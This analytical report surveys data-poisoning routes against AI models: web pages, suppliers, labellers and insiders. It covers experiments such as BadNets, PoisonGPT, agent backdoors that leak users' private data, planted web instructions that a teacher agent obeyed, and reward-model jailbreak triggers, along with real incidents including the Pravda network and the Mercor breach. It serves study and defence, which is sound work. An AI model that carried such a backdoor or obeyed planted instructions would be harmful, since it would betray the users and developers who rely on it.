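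Advertisements are a poor route for poisoning, although anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when a person opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside isolated frames that the surrounding page cannot access, and the little text that did reach the page came from the advertising platforms, not the advertisers. The middle factor in the formula is therefore close to zero, and so is the product.

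Survival also varies widely between developers. Zhang and colleagues ran text from Poison Fountain, the error-serving tool in their study, through three public curation pipelines. The C4 pipeline kept 50.8% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. But DCLM's pipeline also kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages, so its low figure is less reassuring than it looks. The test used whole pages of poison rather than comments, so these rates can't simply replace the 0.055, but they show that the survival rate in one pipeline is a poor guide to the rate in another. Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks, which passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same texts.

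They also provide a rare check of such estimates against a real dataset. Two Common Crawl releases from 2025 contained 36 pages from one of the crawler traps they studied. Their reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the trap's archived pages, which predicts about one page in the released dataset. They searched that dataset and found exactly one. A single page is thin evidence, but it confirms that unwanted text can get from a live site into a published training set, at about the expected rate.

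When a developer has a model rewrite the web text, the rewriting removes odd-looking poison much more reliably than ordinary persuasion. Graf and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rephrase pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while gibberish of the kind used for the 250-document backdoor survived in 1.2%. For a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time.

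### What remains in the trained model

Poisoned pages in a dataset only help an attacker if they change the model. Graf and colleagues pretrained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Their poison praised one company over its rival in three pairs, one each of car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers. It was meant to create a general slant rather than a backdoor, so it had no trigger. They tested each model on pairs of answers that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's chosen company.

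Clean models chose the favourite slightly more than half the time. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining tokens raised the figure from 52.5% to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples, which removed most of the shift. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept about 14%.

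Graf and colleagues report poison as a share of training tokens, but their results can also be arranged by the total amount of poison, because model size determines the number of training tokens. The table pairs small and large models that were trained on similar amounts of poison, at rates that differ by a factor of ten. Shifts are in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size.

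| Parameters | Poison rate (share of pretraining tokens) | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
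| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |

After pretraining, the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than the rate does. The shifts match closely in two of the pairs and less closely in the middle one. They also seem to level off at about 20 points, which would make any two heavily poisoned models look alike. Even so, the result gives some support to the rule of Souly and colleagues, and it comes from a different laboratory and concerns a different kind of behaviour.

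The pattern does not hold after fine-tuning, when the larger model in every pair shows less than half the shift of the smaller one. Larger models may learn more from clean examples as well as from poisoned ones, though nobody has tested that explanation here. Graf and colleagues also questioned the pretrained models in the same format as the poison but the fine-tuned models in a chat format, so some of the slant may have survived undetected. The remaining shifts in the larger models, two or three points on 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, are hard to tell from noise. The least conspicuous poison, written without question-and-answer labels, left no positive shift in the largest model after fine-tuning.

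### Whether the two results can be joined

Graf and colleagues combine the two studies. Their arithmetic is correct, but the two numbers they use measure different things. They divide the 250 documents by their inclusion rate and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is within reach of automated tools.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and a 37.5-word comment is perhaps 50 tokens, so matching the total amount of poisoned text would take more than 8,000 comments. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect depends on the number of documents or on their total length, so nobody knows whether 250 short comments would do anything.

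The texts differ in content as well as length. Graf and colleagues measured survival with fluent sentences about well-known companies, while the backdoor relied on gibberish, which a quality filter might treat quite differently. If a developer rewrote all its web text, the 1.2% survival rate for gibberish would raise the number of pages an attacker needs from 186,000 to more than 15 million.

Replacing the backdoor with the slant removes the mismatch but makes the attack look much less attractive. The lowest poison rate for the 1.3-billion-parameter model amounted to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get a shift of 11 points before fine-tuning and about two points after it.

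An outsider can probably get some text into a large training set, and a few hundred documents can create a simple backdoor once they are in the set. But nobody has shown in a single experiment that text an outsider could plausibly place survives curation and still changes a finished model of commercial size. The one-route view from the previous section is therefore weaker than its supporters might hope, though it hasn't been refuted.

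An experiment to settle the matter would have to cover the whole path from the attacker's effort to the model a customer uses. Researchers would insert a known number of passages, of a length and style that outsiders can actually produce, into an offline copy of a crawl. They would run the copy through a complete curation pipeline, pretrain models of several sizes on the output, and put them through full post-training. They would then measure the attack success rate with and without the trigger and compare the results with those of clean models. Testing both a backdoor and a slant in the same models would show how much the threshold depends on the behaviour, and varying the number of passages separately from their length would show which matters.

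A parallel set of models would receive the same number of passages *after* curation. If those models misbehaved and the others did not, the pipeline would be doing more than reducing the number of poisoned passages. If the number of passages an attacker had to place stayed about the same as models grew, the near-constant rule would hold from the web page through to the finished product. If it rose, because fine-tuning removes the poison's effects more thoroughly from larger models, the biggest developers would have less to fear from the open web than the 250-document result suggests. The full experiment would take a lot of compute, since every size and every dose needs its own pretraining run. Resuming from saved checkpoints, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, would take less.

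## What suppliers and insiders can do that web pages cannot

Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider would have to try roughly 186,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. Someone who can write to the finished training file only has to add 250 entries. Souly and colleagues did this, so their result is better evidence of what a data supplier or an employee could do than of what the author of a web page could do.

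A supplier or insider can place poisoned data in a late training stage, where datasets are small and little clean training follows. A labeller can change which of two answers is marked as better without altering the text of either, so a filter that checks only the text won't detect the change. Someone who handles the model file can change the weights directly, or change the records that customers use to check the file. These attackers are less anonymous than someone who posts a comment on a public page, because only a limited number of people could have edited a particular file, and the system that gave them access may have logged the edit.

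### Models from a supplier

The worry about suppliers goes back to the stop-sign experiment of 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who can't afford to train a model and either pays somebody else to do it or downloads a finished model and adapts it. The customer tests the model on pictures that the supplier has never seen and accepts it if

A(F, D) ≥ a*

where A is the accuracy of the model F on the test pictures D, and a* is the lowest accuracy the customer will tolerate. A dishonest supplier wants the model to pass this test and still misread any picture that contains the trigger. These aims hardly conflict, because the customer doesn't know the trigger and so has no pictures of it in D.

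The researchers used a dataset of 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and added copies with a small sticker on the sign and a false label. They tried three stickers, and each resulting detector mistook more than 90% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. The three detectors' average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean detector, so a customer would have had little reason to reject any of them.

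To imitate a customer who adapts a downloaded model, the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The adapted model was 61.6% accurate on signs with stickers, compared with 70.2% for a model adapted from a detector without a backdoor. The researchers then amplified the neurons in the US model that responded to the sticker and adapted it again. Accuracy on signs with stickers fell to 45.1%. On ordinary signs it was 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for the model without a backdoor.

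The abstract of *BadNets* reports the resulting 25-point drop but doesn't mention the amplification. Poisoned data alone accounted for about a third of the drop. The rest came from editing the weights, which someone who only controls a web page cannot do.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models at the time. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection, listed 39 models, and 22 of the pages it linked to gave no hash for checking the download. The file for one well-known model didn't match its published hash, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers suspected that the developer had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. But the collection was a wiki, so an attacker who redirected an entry to a malicious file could also have published a matching hash, and the file would have passed the check.

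*PoisonGPT*, a demonstration from 2023, is an example of what NIST calls model poisoning. Huynh and Hardouin took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a published editing method to change one fact in its weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under an account whose name differed from EleutherAI's by one letter. The demonstration involved no poisoned training data, although it often appears in lists of data-poisoning cases, including the memorandum by Hershkovitz.

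Huynh and Hardouin stress that standard tests would miss the edit, because accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark changed by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen tests how models handle hateful language, and nobody would expect a false claim about the moon landing to affect the score. A customer who asked about the moon landing would have noticed the error at once. Their general point still holds, since no customer can check every fact. They also had a tool to sell for proving where a model came from.

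The demonstration shows that uploading a poisoned model is easy, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone would use it. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. Only EleutherAI's administrators could upload files to its real account, so the attack depended on a customer mistyping the name or not looking closely.

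Each planted web page is a separate attempt, so a few may get through even if most fail. With a supplier, all of the poison gets through if anyone adopts the product, and otherwise none does.

Customers who adopt a poisoned model have limited ways to detect the problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme that the US intelligence community started in 2019 to study hidden backdoors. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully vet all the public data and outside models it uses. The programme's teams developed two main ways of inspecting a finished model. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. The other searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. It worked better on larger models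 but takes far more computation. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem for both methods because there are so many possible text inputs.

Researchers have found that models pick up accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. This makes it hard for a customer to tell whether a suspicious result comes from sabotage or ordinary bad training, and the supplier can always say it was bad training.

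### Poisoned training for agents

The most complete experiments on suppliers concern agents, which developers train on traces, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned this training in three ways: adding poisoned traces to the fine-tuning data, starting from a model that already had a backdoor, and planting instructions in the environment where another agent was collecting traces. In each case, they wanted an agent that sends a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appears and otherwise works normally.

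The experiments used two sets of test tasks. τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, with tools for looking up and changing orders. WebArena gives an agent tasks to complete on working copies of websites. The table shows the main results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The poison rate is the share of examples in the fine-tuning set that were poisoned.

| What the attacker controls | Tasks | Poison | Attack success rate |
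|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the fine-tuning traces | Customer service | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Some of the fine-tuning traces | Web errands | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| The starting model | Customer service | 50% in the earlier training, none afterwards | Above 90% |
| The starting model | Web errands | 25% in the earlier training, none afterwards | 100% |
| A tool used during data collection | Customer service | 200 examples (5%) | 100% |
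| Pages visited during data collection | Web errands | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

When the researchers added poisoned traces directly, the backdoor appeared abruptly. In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1%, but 100 were enough for 97%. In the web tasks, the smallest number with any effect was 225. These thresholds are well below the 750 examples that *SilentCall* reports as the minimum for making an agent issue a hidden command. Both results concern agents and fine-tuning, so the difference suggests that no single count can serve as a general safety limit.

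Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because fine-tuning on the poisoned data improved the agents' performance on legitimate tasks about as much as clean data did. A supplier of such traces could truthfully advertise the improvement.

Boisvert and colleagues also ran the data through four guardrail models, which developers use to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples in either set of tasks. OpenAI's guardrail caught the most, but it flagged clean examples even more often than poisoned ones. It flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer service. Agents also routinely send data to servers, so a guardrail that looks at one step at a time can't easily detect when doing so is harmful.

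The experiments with backdoored starting models simulate a customer who downloads a model and adapts it with clean data. The researchers used up to 5,000 clean examples for customer service, and a clean version of the dataset they had earlier poisoned for web errands. The backdoor survived in both cases. They then tried a defence that learns what normal activity inside the model looks like and flags departures from it. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks.

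This part of the study favored the attacker because the starting models were trained on data in which a quarter or a half of the examples were poisoned, far more than the 1% to 2.5% that had been enough to create a backdoor. These tests don't show whether a lightly poisoned model would keep its backdoor as firmly. The researchers did, however, train a customer-service model with a 5% poison rate using reinforcement learning that rewarded only finishing the task. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, and the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The reward did not discourage the agent from leaking the data, because it could do so and still finish the task.

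Larger models gave no protection. At the same 5% rate, the attack's success rate was 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The choice of malicious action mattered more. When the researchers trained a web agent to go to an attacker's site instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, a failure a customer would soon notice. Triggers made of random characters also worked much worse than natural-looking text, so a defender searching the data for gibberish would be looking for the least effective triggers.

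The attack on data collection makes it harder to separate outsiders from suppliers and insiders. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model explore websites, then train a smaller "student" on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in some of the pages. The teacher followed them, the traces passed filtering by other models, and the student learned the same behavior. The attacker never touches the training data and may own only a website, but the poison still enters fine-tuning, a stage that web pages were not supposed to reach directly. Hershkovitz expects AI agents with access to internal data to become a new kind of insider if attackers compromise them. A hijacked teacher comes close to that description, because the developer relies on it to write training data while an outsider's instructions influence what it writes.

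It isn't clear how often this would work outside the laboratory. The researchers made sure that the teacher saw the planted instructions, but a real teacher might never visit the attacker's page. They also tested the student with the same instructions that had fooled the teacher, which is close to ordinary prompt injection. Before fine-tuning, the student obeyed them 17% of the time in customer service and 41% of the time in the web tasks. The rise to 100% and 91.7% is large, but learning to follow web pages better might make an agent more obedient even without poisoned data. Comparing the results with those of a student trained on unpoisoned traces would help test this.

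One guardrail did much better on the web traces, catching 69.3% of the poisoned ones with no false alarms, presumably because the planted instructions were still visible in them. Boisvert and colleagues note that several hundred poisoned examples would remain, more than the 225 that had some effect in their first experiment. But the attack only began to work at 225, and they did not train a model on the filtered data. In customer service, the best guardrail caught only about a fifth of the poisoned examples, which would leave 158, well above the 100 that had been enough before.

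### Labellers and the reward model

Preference data gives an insider a different kind of influence. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagined a dishonest labeller whose job is to write prompts that might lead a model to say something harmful and to mark the safer of two answers. The labeller adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer instead. In the notation used earlier for preference training, the attacker wants a reward model for which

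r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻), but r(T(x), y⁻) > r(T(x), y⁺)

where y⁺ is the safe answer, y⁻ the harmful one, and T(x) the prompt x with the trigger added. If the language model then learns from these scores, the trigger should unlock harmful answers to any request, including requests on subjects that the labeller never touched.

The researchers simulated this by adding a trigger and swapping the labels in part of a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. With only 212 of the comparisons (0.5%) poisoned, the smaller of two reward models preferred the safe answer 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 73.3%. Without the trigger, it did as well as before. With 4% poisoned, the figure with the trigger fell to about 30%.

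Getting the backdoor into the finished language model took ten times as much poisoned data: 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, for models with both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. This is probably because the labeller doesn't control the last step, reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. A corrupted score can therefore encourage only harmful answers that the model actually produces. Human labellers also often disagree, and Rando and Tramèr suggest that a method built to tolerate honest disagreement may also tolerate some deliberately false labels.

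A narrower attack needed less poisoned data. When the researchers poisoned only prompts about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough for that subject, but the backdoor worked poorly on others. Fine-tuning on the poisoned answers without reinforcement learning did not produce a general backdoor. Reinforcement learning made the attack harder to carry out, but it also let the backdoor spread to new subjects.

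The share of poisoned examples may matter more in preference data than in pretraining, where the number needed is nearly constant. In one test, two rounds of reinforcement learning at a 3% poison rate produced a weaker backdoor than one round at 5%, although the two rounds used more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share matters more than the number. If so, a bigger preference dataset would dilute a dishonest labeller's work. The evidence is thin, because the second round repeated examples instead of adding new ones, and the researchers did not vary the size of the dataset.

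The experiment makes three assumptions that favour the attacker: nobody checks the labels, the same person writes a prompt and ranks the answers, and the developer reuses the prompts for reinforcement learning. The attack as described would fail if different people wrote the prompts and ranked the answers. However, the gap between 0.5% and 5% may not protect developers who use direct preference optimisation, which has no reward model.

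Rando and Tramèr themselves call poisoning 5% of the labels "likely impractical", but that depends on how a developer divides the work. In a team of twenty who label equal amounts, one person produces 5% of the labels. With a thousand labellers, fifty would have to cooperate, and any of them could expose the others.

### How many crowd workers are malicious

Hershkovitz's memorandum is less reassuring about labellers. It reports that 25% to 35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, look suspicious or unreliable, and that insincere answers rose by more than 200% between 2018 and 2020. It argues that if so many workers are unreliable, a coordinated group of only 3% to 5% could systematically change a model.

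The first two figures come from Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, and Hershkovitz reports them accurately. But they describe people answering political surveys, not people labelling training data. Ahler and colleagues counted answers as doubtful if, for example, they came from an internet address that had already completed the survey or had got round a location restriction, or if the respondent gave a string of implausible answers. Most of this is to be expected from people who want to be paid quickly or who give false answers for fun, such as claiming to have an artificial limb. Surveys are also unusually easy to cheat on because an opinion has no right answer, whereas someone who pays for image labels can check the work by mixing in pictures whose labels are already known.

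Carelessness and malice also affect the data differently. Ahler and colleagues found that the poor answers shrank the effects they were measuring by roughly 10% to 30%, as random noise usually does. A backdoor requires errors that all point in the same direction and coincide with a trigger. A high rate of careless work does help a saboteur, because a few deliberate errors are harder to spot among many accidental ones, but it isn't evidence of how many saboteurs there are. Hershkovitz concedes that the unreliable workers are not necessarily malicious, but the comparison with 3% to 5% still suggests that the larger number is a pool of potential attackers.

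Hershkovitz cites *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, by Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), for the 3% to 5% figure. They measured the share of labels that an attacker changes, not the share of workers who are dishonest. They changed 1,000 labels, or 2%, in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and left the pictures unchanged. The resulting model gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.4% of pictures containing the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.8 points.

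Nobody inspecting the pictures would have found a trigger in any of them. Jha and colleagues chose which labels to change by first training backdoored models of their own. A group of workers could do the same only if they saw enough of the dataset and got to label the right pictures. If the marketplace hands out pictures at random, or asks several people to label each one, a group making up 2% of the workers doesn't control the particular 2% of labels the attack needs to change. The study supports the view that changing labels alone can create a backdoor, but the figure for annotators is Hershkovitz's extrapolation.

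The same study is also relevant to suppliers, because labels can come from another model. Developers often train a small "student" on the answers of a larger "teacher", much as the Olmo developers used answers from DeepSeek R1. Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor didn't transfer to the student. The teacher responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time, but the student did so only 0.2% of the time, because it never saw the trigger during training. The backdoor did transfer when they designed the teacher's answers for that purpose. These were image models, and a language model's written answers contain much more than a label, so the result shows a possible weakness in this kind of training but doesn't measure how serious it is for chatbots.

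### Comparing the routes

Labellers have the least power of any insider. An engineer who can edit the training file, the training code or the finished weights doesn't need to control a large share of the labels or depend on how the reward model responds to them. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes simulated attacks in which IBM's security testers used valid but stolen credentials to get similar access and replace clients' stored models. The testers designed the replacements to run malicious code, not to change what a model had learned.

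How much an engineer can do unnoticed depends on the developer's safeguards. If a second person has to approve every change to the data, a lone insider needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse. If the storage system keeps old versions, investigators can see what changed and when. The table assumes ordinary precautions and lists the positions within each route separately, because those positions differ as much as the routes do.

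| Route and position | Access needed | Stage reached | Certainty of inclusion | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web: author of a page or comment | The ability to publish | Pretraining; fine-tuning if a data-collecting agent visits | Low for each page | Page histories, domain records, archived copies |
| Supply chain: publisher of a dataset | An account or a contract | Whichever stage uses the dataset | High once a developer adopts it, less any filtering | The published file and the account behind it |
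| Supply chain: publisher of a model | An account or a contract | The weights, before the customer's own training | Complete for customers who use that copy | The file, which investigators can compare with an original if one exists |
| Insider: labeller | Paid work on the project | Fine-tuning and preference training | High for each label unless others check it, but limited to that person's share | A worker account, payments and a record of every label |
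| Insider: engineer | Permission to edit data, code or weights | Any | Close to complete without a second reviewer | Access logs and earlier versions, if the developer keeps them |

Attackers who have more certain control over a file mostly run a higher risk of being identified, because systems that let people change files usually require them to say who they are. Public model-sharing sites are the main exception. *PoisonGPT* demonstrated complete control over a model's weights with only a free account under a misspelled name. Such an attacker has some of an insider's power and much of an outsider's anonymity, but has to persuade a stranger to download the file.

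## What has happened in practice

Real poisoning incidents are harder to study than experiments, in which researchers know what they changed and can test the model afterwards. Outsiders can rarely do either, because most developers keep their training data private and few attackers explain what they did. Five questions apply to every case: which routes the attacker used, whether training data changed, whether anyone showed an effect on a model, whether the effect lasted, and whether anyone identified the attacker.

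Headlines are a poor guide to the second question because security reporters call a software package "poisoned" if somebody has hidden malicious code in it, even if the package has nothing to do with training data.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. It linked the network's sites to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says the network launched in April 2022. The sites look independent, but they republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, on about 150 domains and in dozens of languages.

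The network's reason for publishing so much is a matter of inference. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network probably existed mainly to manipulate AI rather than to reach human readers. This tactic is now called "LLM grooming".

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the sites in Wikipedia articles, in chatbot answers, and in Community Notes on X, which are corrections that users attach to other people's posts. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst. On Wikipedia and X, the number of links had grown exponentially since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Atlantic Council warned that Western users would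 encounter Russian propaganda in chatbots trained on material such as Wikipedia. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* makes the stronger claim that the network succeeds in polluting language models.

Wikipedia's links to Pravda articles don't show that the articles' false claims entered training data. A footnote that cites a Pravda article adds a web address to Wikipedia's text, not the article itself. A false claim enters training data through Wikipedia only if an editor repeats it in the entry and it is still there when somebody copies the page. A link might also lead a crawler to the Pravda site, but the article would then go through the same filters as any other page. Filters like those for Olmo 3, which removed duplicates and everything that wasn't in English, would probably discard much of the Pravda network's content, because the network copies its articles and translates them into dozens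 of languages.

The most quoted figure in the case is that chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims a third of the time. NewsGuard had traced 207 false claims to the network, and it tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of them. It phrased each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of responses, gave no answer in 18.22%, and refuted it in about 48%. The 33.55% includes responses to the third kind of prompt, which more or less asked for propaganda.

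Commentators disagree about how the claims reached the chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says the articles entered the training data of major chatbots, and Meduza makes the same assumption in its headline. But in the passage that Meduza quotes, NewsGuard accuses the network of "infiltrating the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", meaning the pages they look up when answering rather than the data they were trained on. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked directly to Pravda articles, which usually means the chatbot had just looked the page up. Hershkovitz lists the network among four prominent poisoning cases but claims more cautiously that its material "may later be scraped" into training data or come up through retrieval.

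Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots about claims that the network promotes. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers offered another explanation for the failures, data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable sources that a search turns up propaganda. Much of the gap between 5% and 33% is probably due to the choice of questions, and both audits were small.

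Repeating the questions with web search switched off would help to separate these explanations. A chatbot that still gave the false answer would have learned it in training, though not necessarily from Pravda. The network copies claims that Russian state media have published, so the model could have learned the falsehood from the original. Even full access to the training data would not entirely settle which copy led to the false answer.

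Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under sanctions, provide better evidence of intent. They set out a strategy to manipulate search engines and AI systems through fake websites and imitations of Wikipedia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026). The documents describe plans but not results. The strategy relies on public web pages, which suggests that its planners thought the web route was worth the effort.

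### Poison Fountain and the Reddit pranksters

Poison Fountain, the anti-crawler tool whose output Zhang and colleagues ran through three curation pipelines, launched in early January 2026. It supplies website owners with faulty computer code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers say they want to damage AI systems, which they regard as a threat to humanity. The Register reported the story first, and Landymore (2026) summarises what The Register's source said in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*.

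The Register's source also said that the organisers work for major US AI companies. If so, the project is the closest of the recent AI cases to a combination of the insider and web routes. Their employment does not by itself make it an insider attack, because an engineer who puts bad code on a public website outside work has the same access to the training set as anyone else with a website. Neither the source's account nor Zhang and colleagues' study describes anyone using a company login to assist the poisoning.

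Inside knowledge could still be useful, since somebody who has worked on a company's filters may know what they miss. Its use would also be very hard to detect from outside. But a campaign against AI gains a lot of attention by presenting itself as the work of insiders, so that claim needs more support than one unnamed person's word.

In January, Landymore thought it too early to say whether many site owners would join or whether developers could easily filter out the material. Zhang and colleagues later found output from such tools in Common Crawl but reported no effect on any model.

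A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI has had more visible but less lasting success. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how members posted the false news that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the claim to people who asked whether the president was dead. The community had 46,000 followers by August, and Reddit took no action against it because it considered the posts obvious satire.

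AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the claim. The summary more likely drew on the posts themselves, since it picked up a dated piece of fake news before any new model was released and appears to have stopped repeating it. No one has shown that a model's weights changed.

### From a security scanner to a training-data supplier

In March 2026, attackers got into the systems of Mercor, which produces training data for AI laboratories, through two pieces of software unrelated to training.

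The first was the security scanner Trivy. Aqua Security, the company behind the tool, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Attackers stole a privileged access token in late February. The Trivy team announced the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the access they still had to publish malicious releases, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran them. The releases then ran the normal security scan, so users saw the output they expected. The team contained the attack about three hours later, but the attackers had returned by 22 March.

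The second, the software library LiteLLM, ran Trivy as part of its release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe the compromised scanner had access to the passwords the project used to publish its software. The attackers then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, also built to steal credentials. Mercor was one of the companies affected.

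Published accounts differ on when the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and Datadog Security Labs both give 24 March, and Datadog dates a similar attack on another package, Telnyx, to 27 March. The later date for LiteLLM may come from confusing the two attacks. The correct date is almost certainly 24 March, which also fits Mercor's account of when the intruder got in.

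LiteLLM and PyPI, the public index from which people download Python software, also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. The first user complaint reached PyPI only after 1 hour and 19 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute window. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times while they were available.

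Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected contractors in June, says that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The Next Web adds that the breach may have exposed how laboratories select and label their training data.

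All of this is theft, but to poison a model through Mercor, the intruder would have had to change training data as well as copy it, and a customer would have had to train on the changed version. Mercor addresses neither possibility in the notice or in its closing statement of 25 June (Mercor, 2026). In the closing statement, it says that the investigation is complete and that the effect on customer information was very limited, because many customers keep the work on their own platforms. An intruder in Mercor's systems would presumably have had no direct way to edit those files. But Mercor doesn't rule out changes to the data it did hold in either document, and no later account of the breach reports any.

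The customers' reactions don't settle whether any data was corrupted, because the press coverage ties their concern to stolen secrets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Mercor claimed in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which seems to conflict with Meta's departure unless Meta left later or Mercor doesn't count it as a frontier lab.

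Police have made some progress in identifying who was responsible. The stolen-credential software carried a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a cybercrime group. Aqua Security warned that the label could be a false flag, but found enough overlap with the group's earlier tools to make it plausible. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that Australian police charged two alleged members on 26 August. One of the charges is unauthorised modification of data, which could cover either data poisoning or planting malicious code in other people's software. Martin reports no allegation that anyone tampered with a training set.

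Estimates of the campaign's scale differ. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) cites an analysis by CloudSEK, a security company, which found that the LiteLLM attack alone took keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian investigators estimate that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations. A stolen key doesn't always lead to a break-in, which may account for the difference. An August entry in the OECD's incident database also gives the higher figure, but it concerns the March attack.

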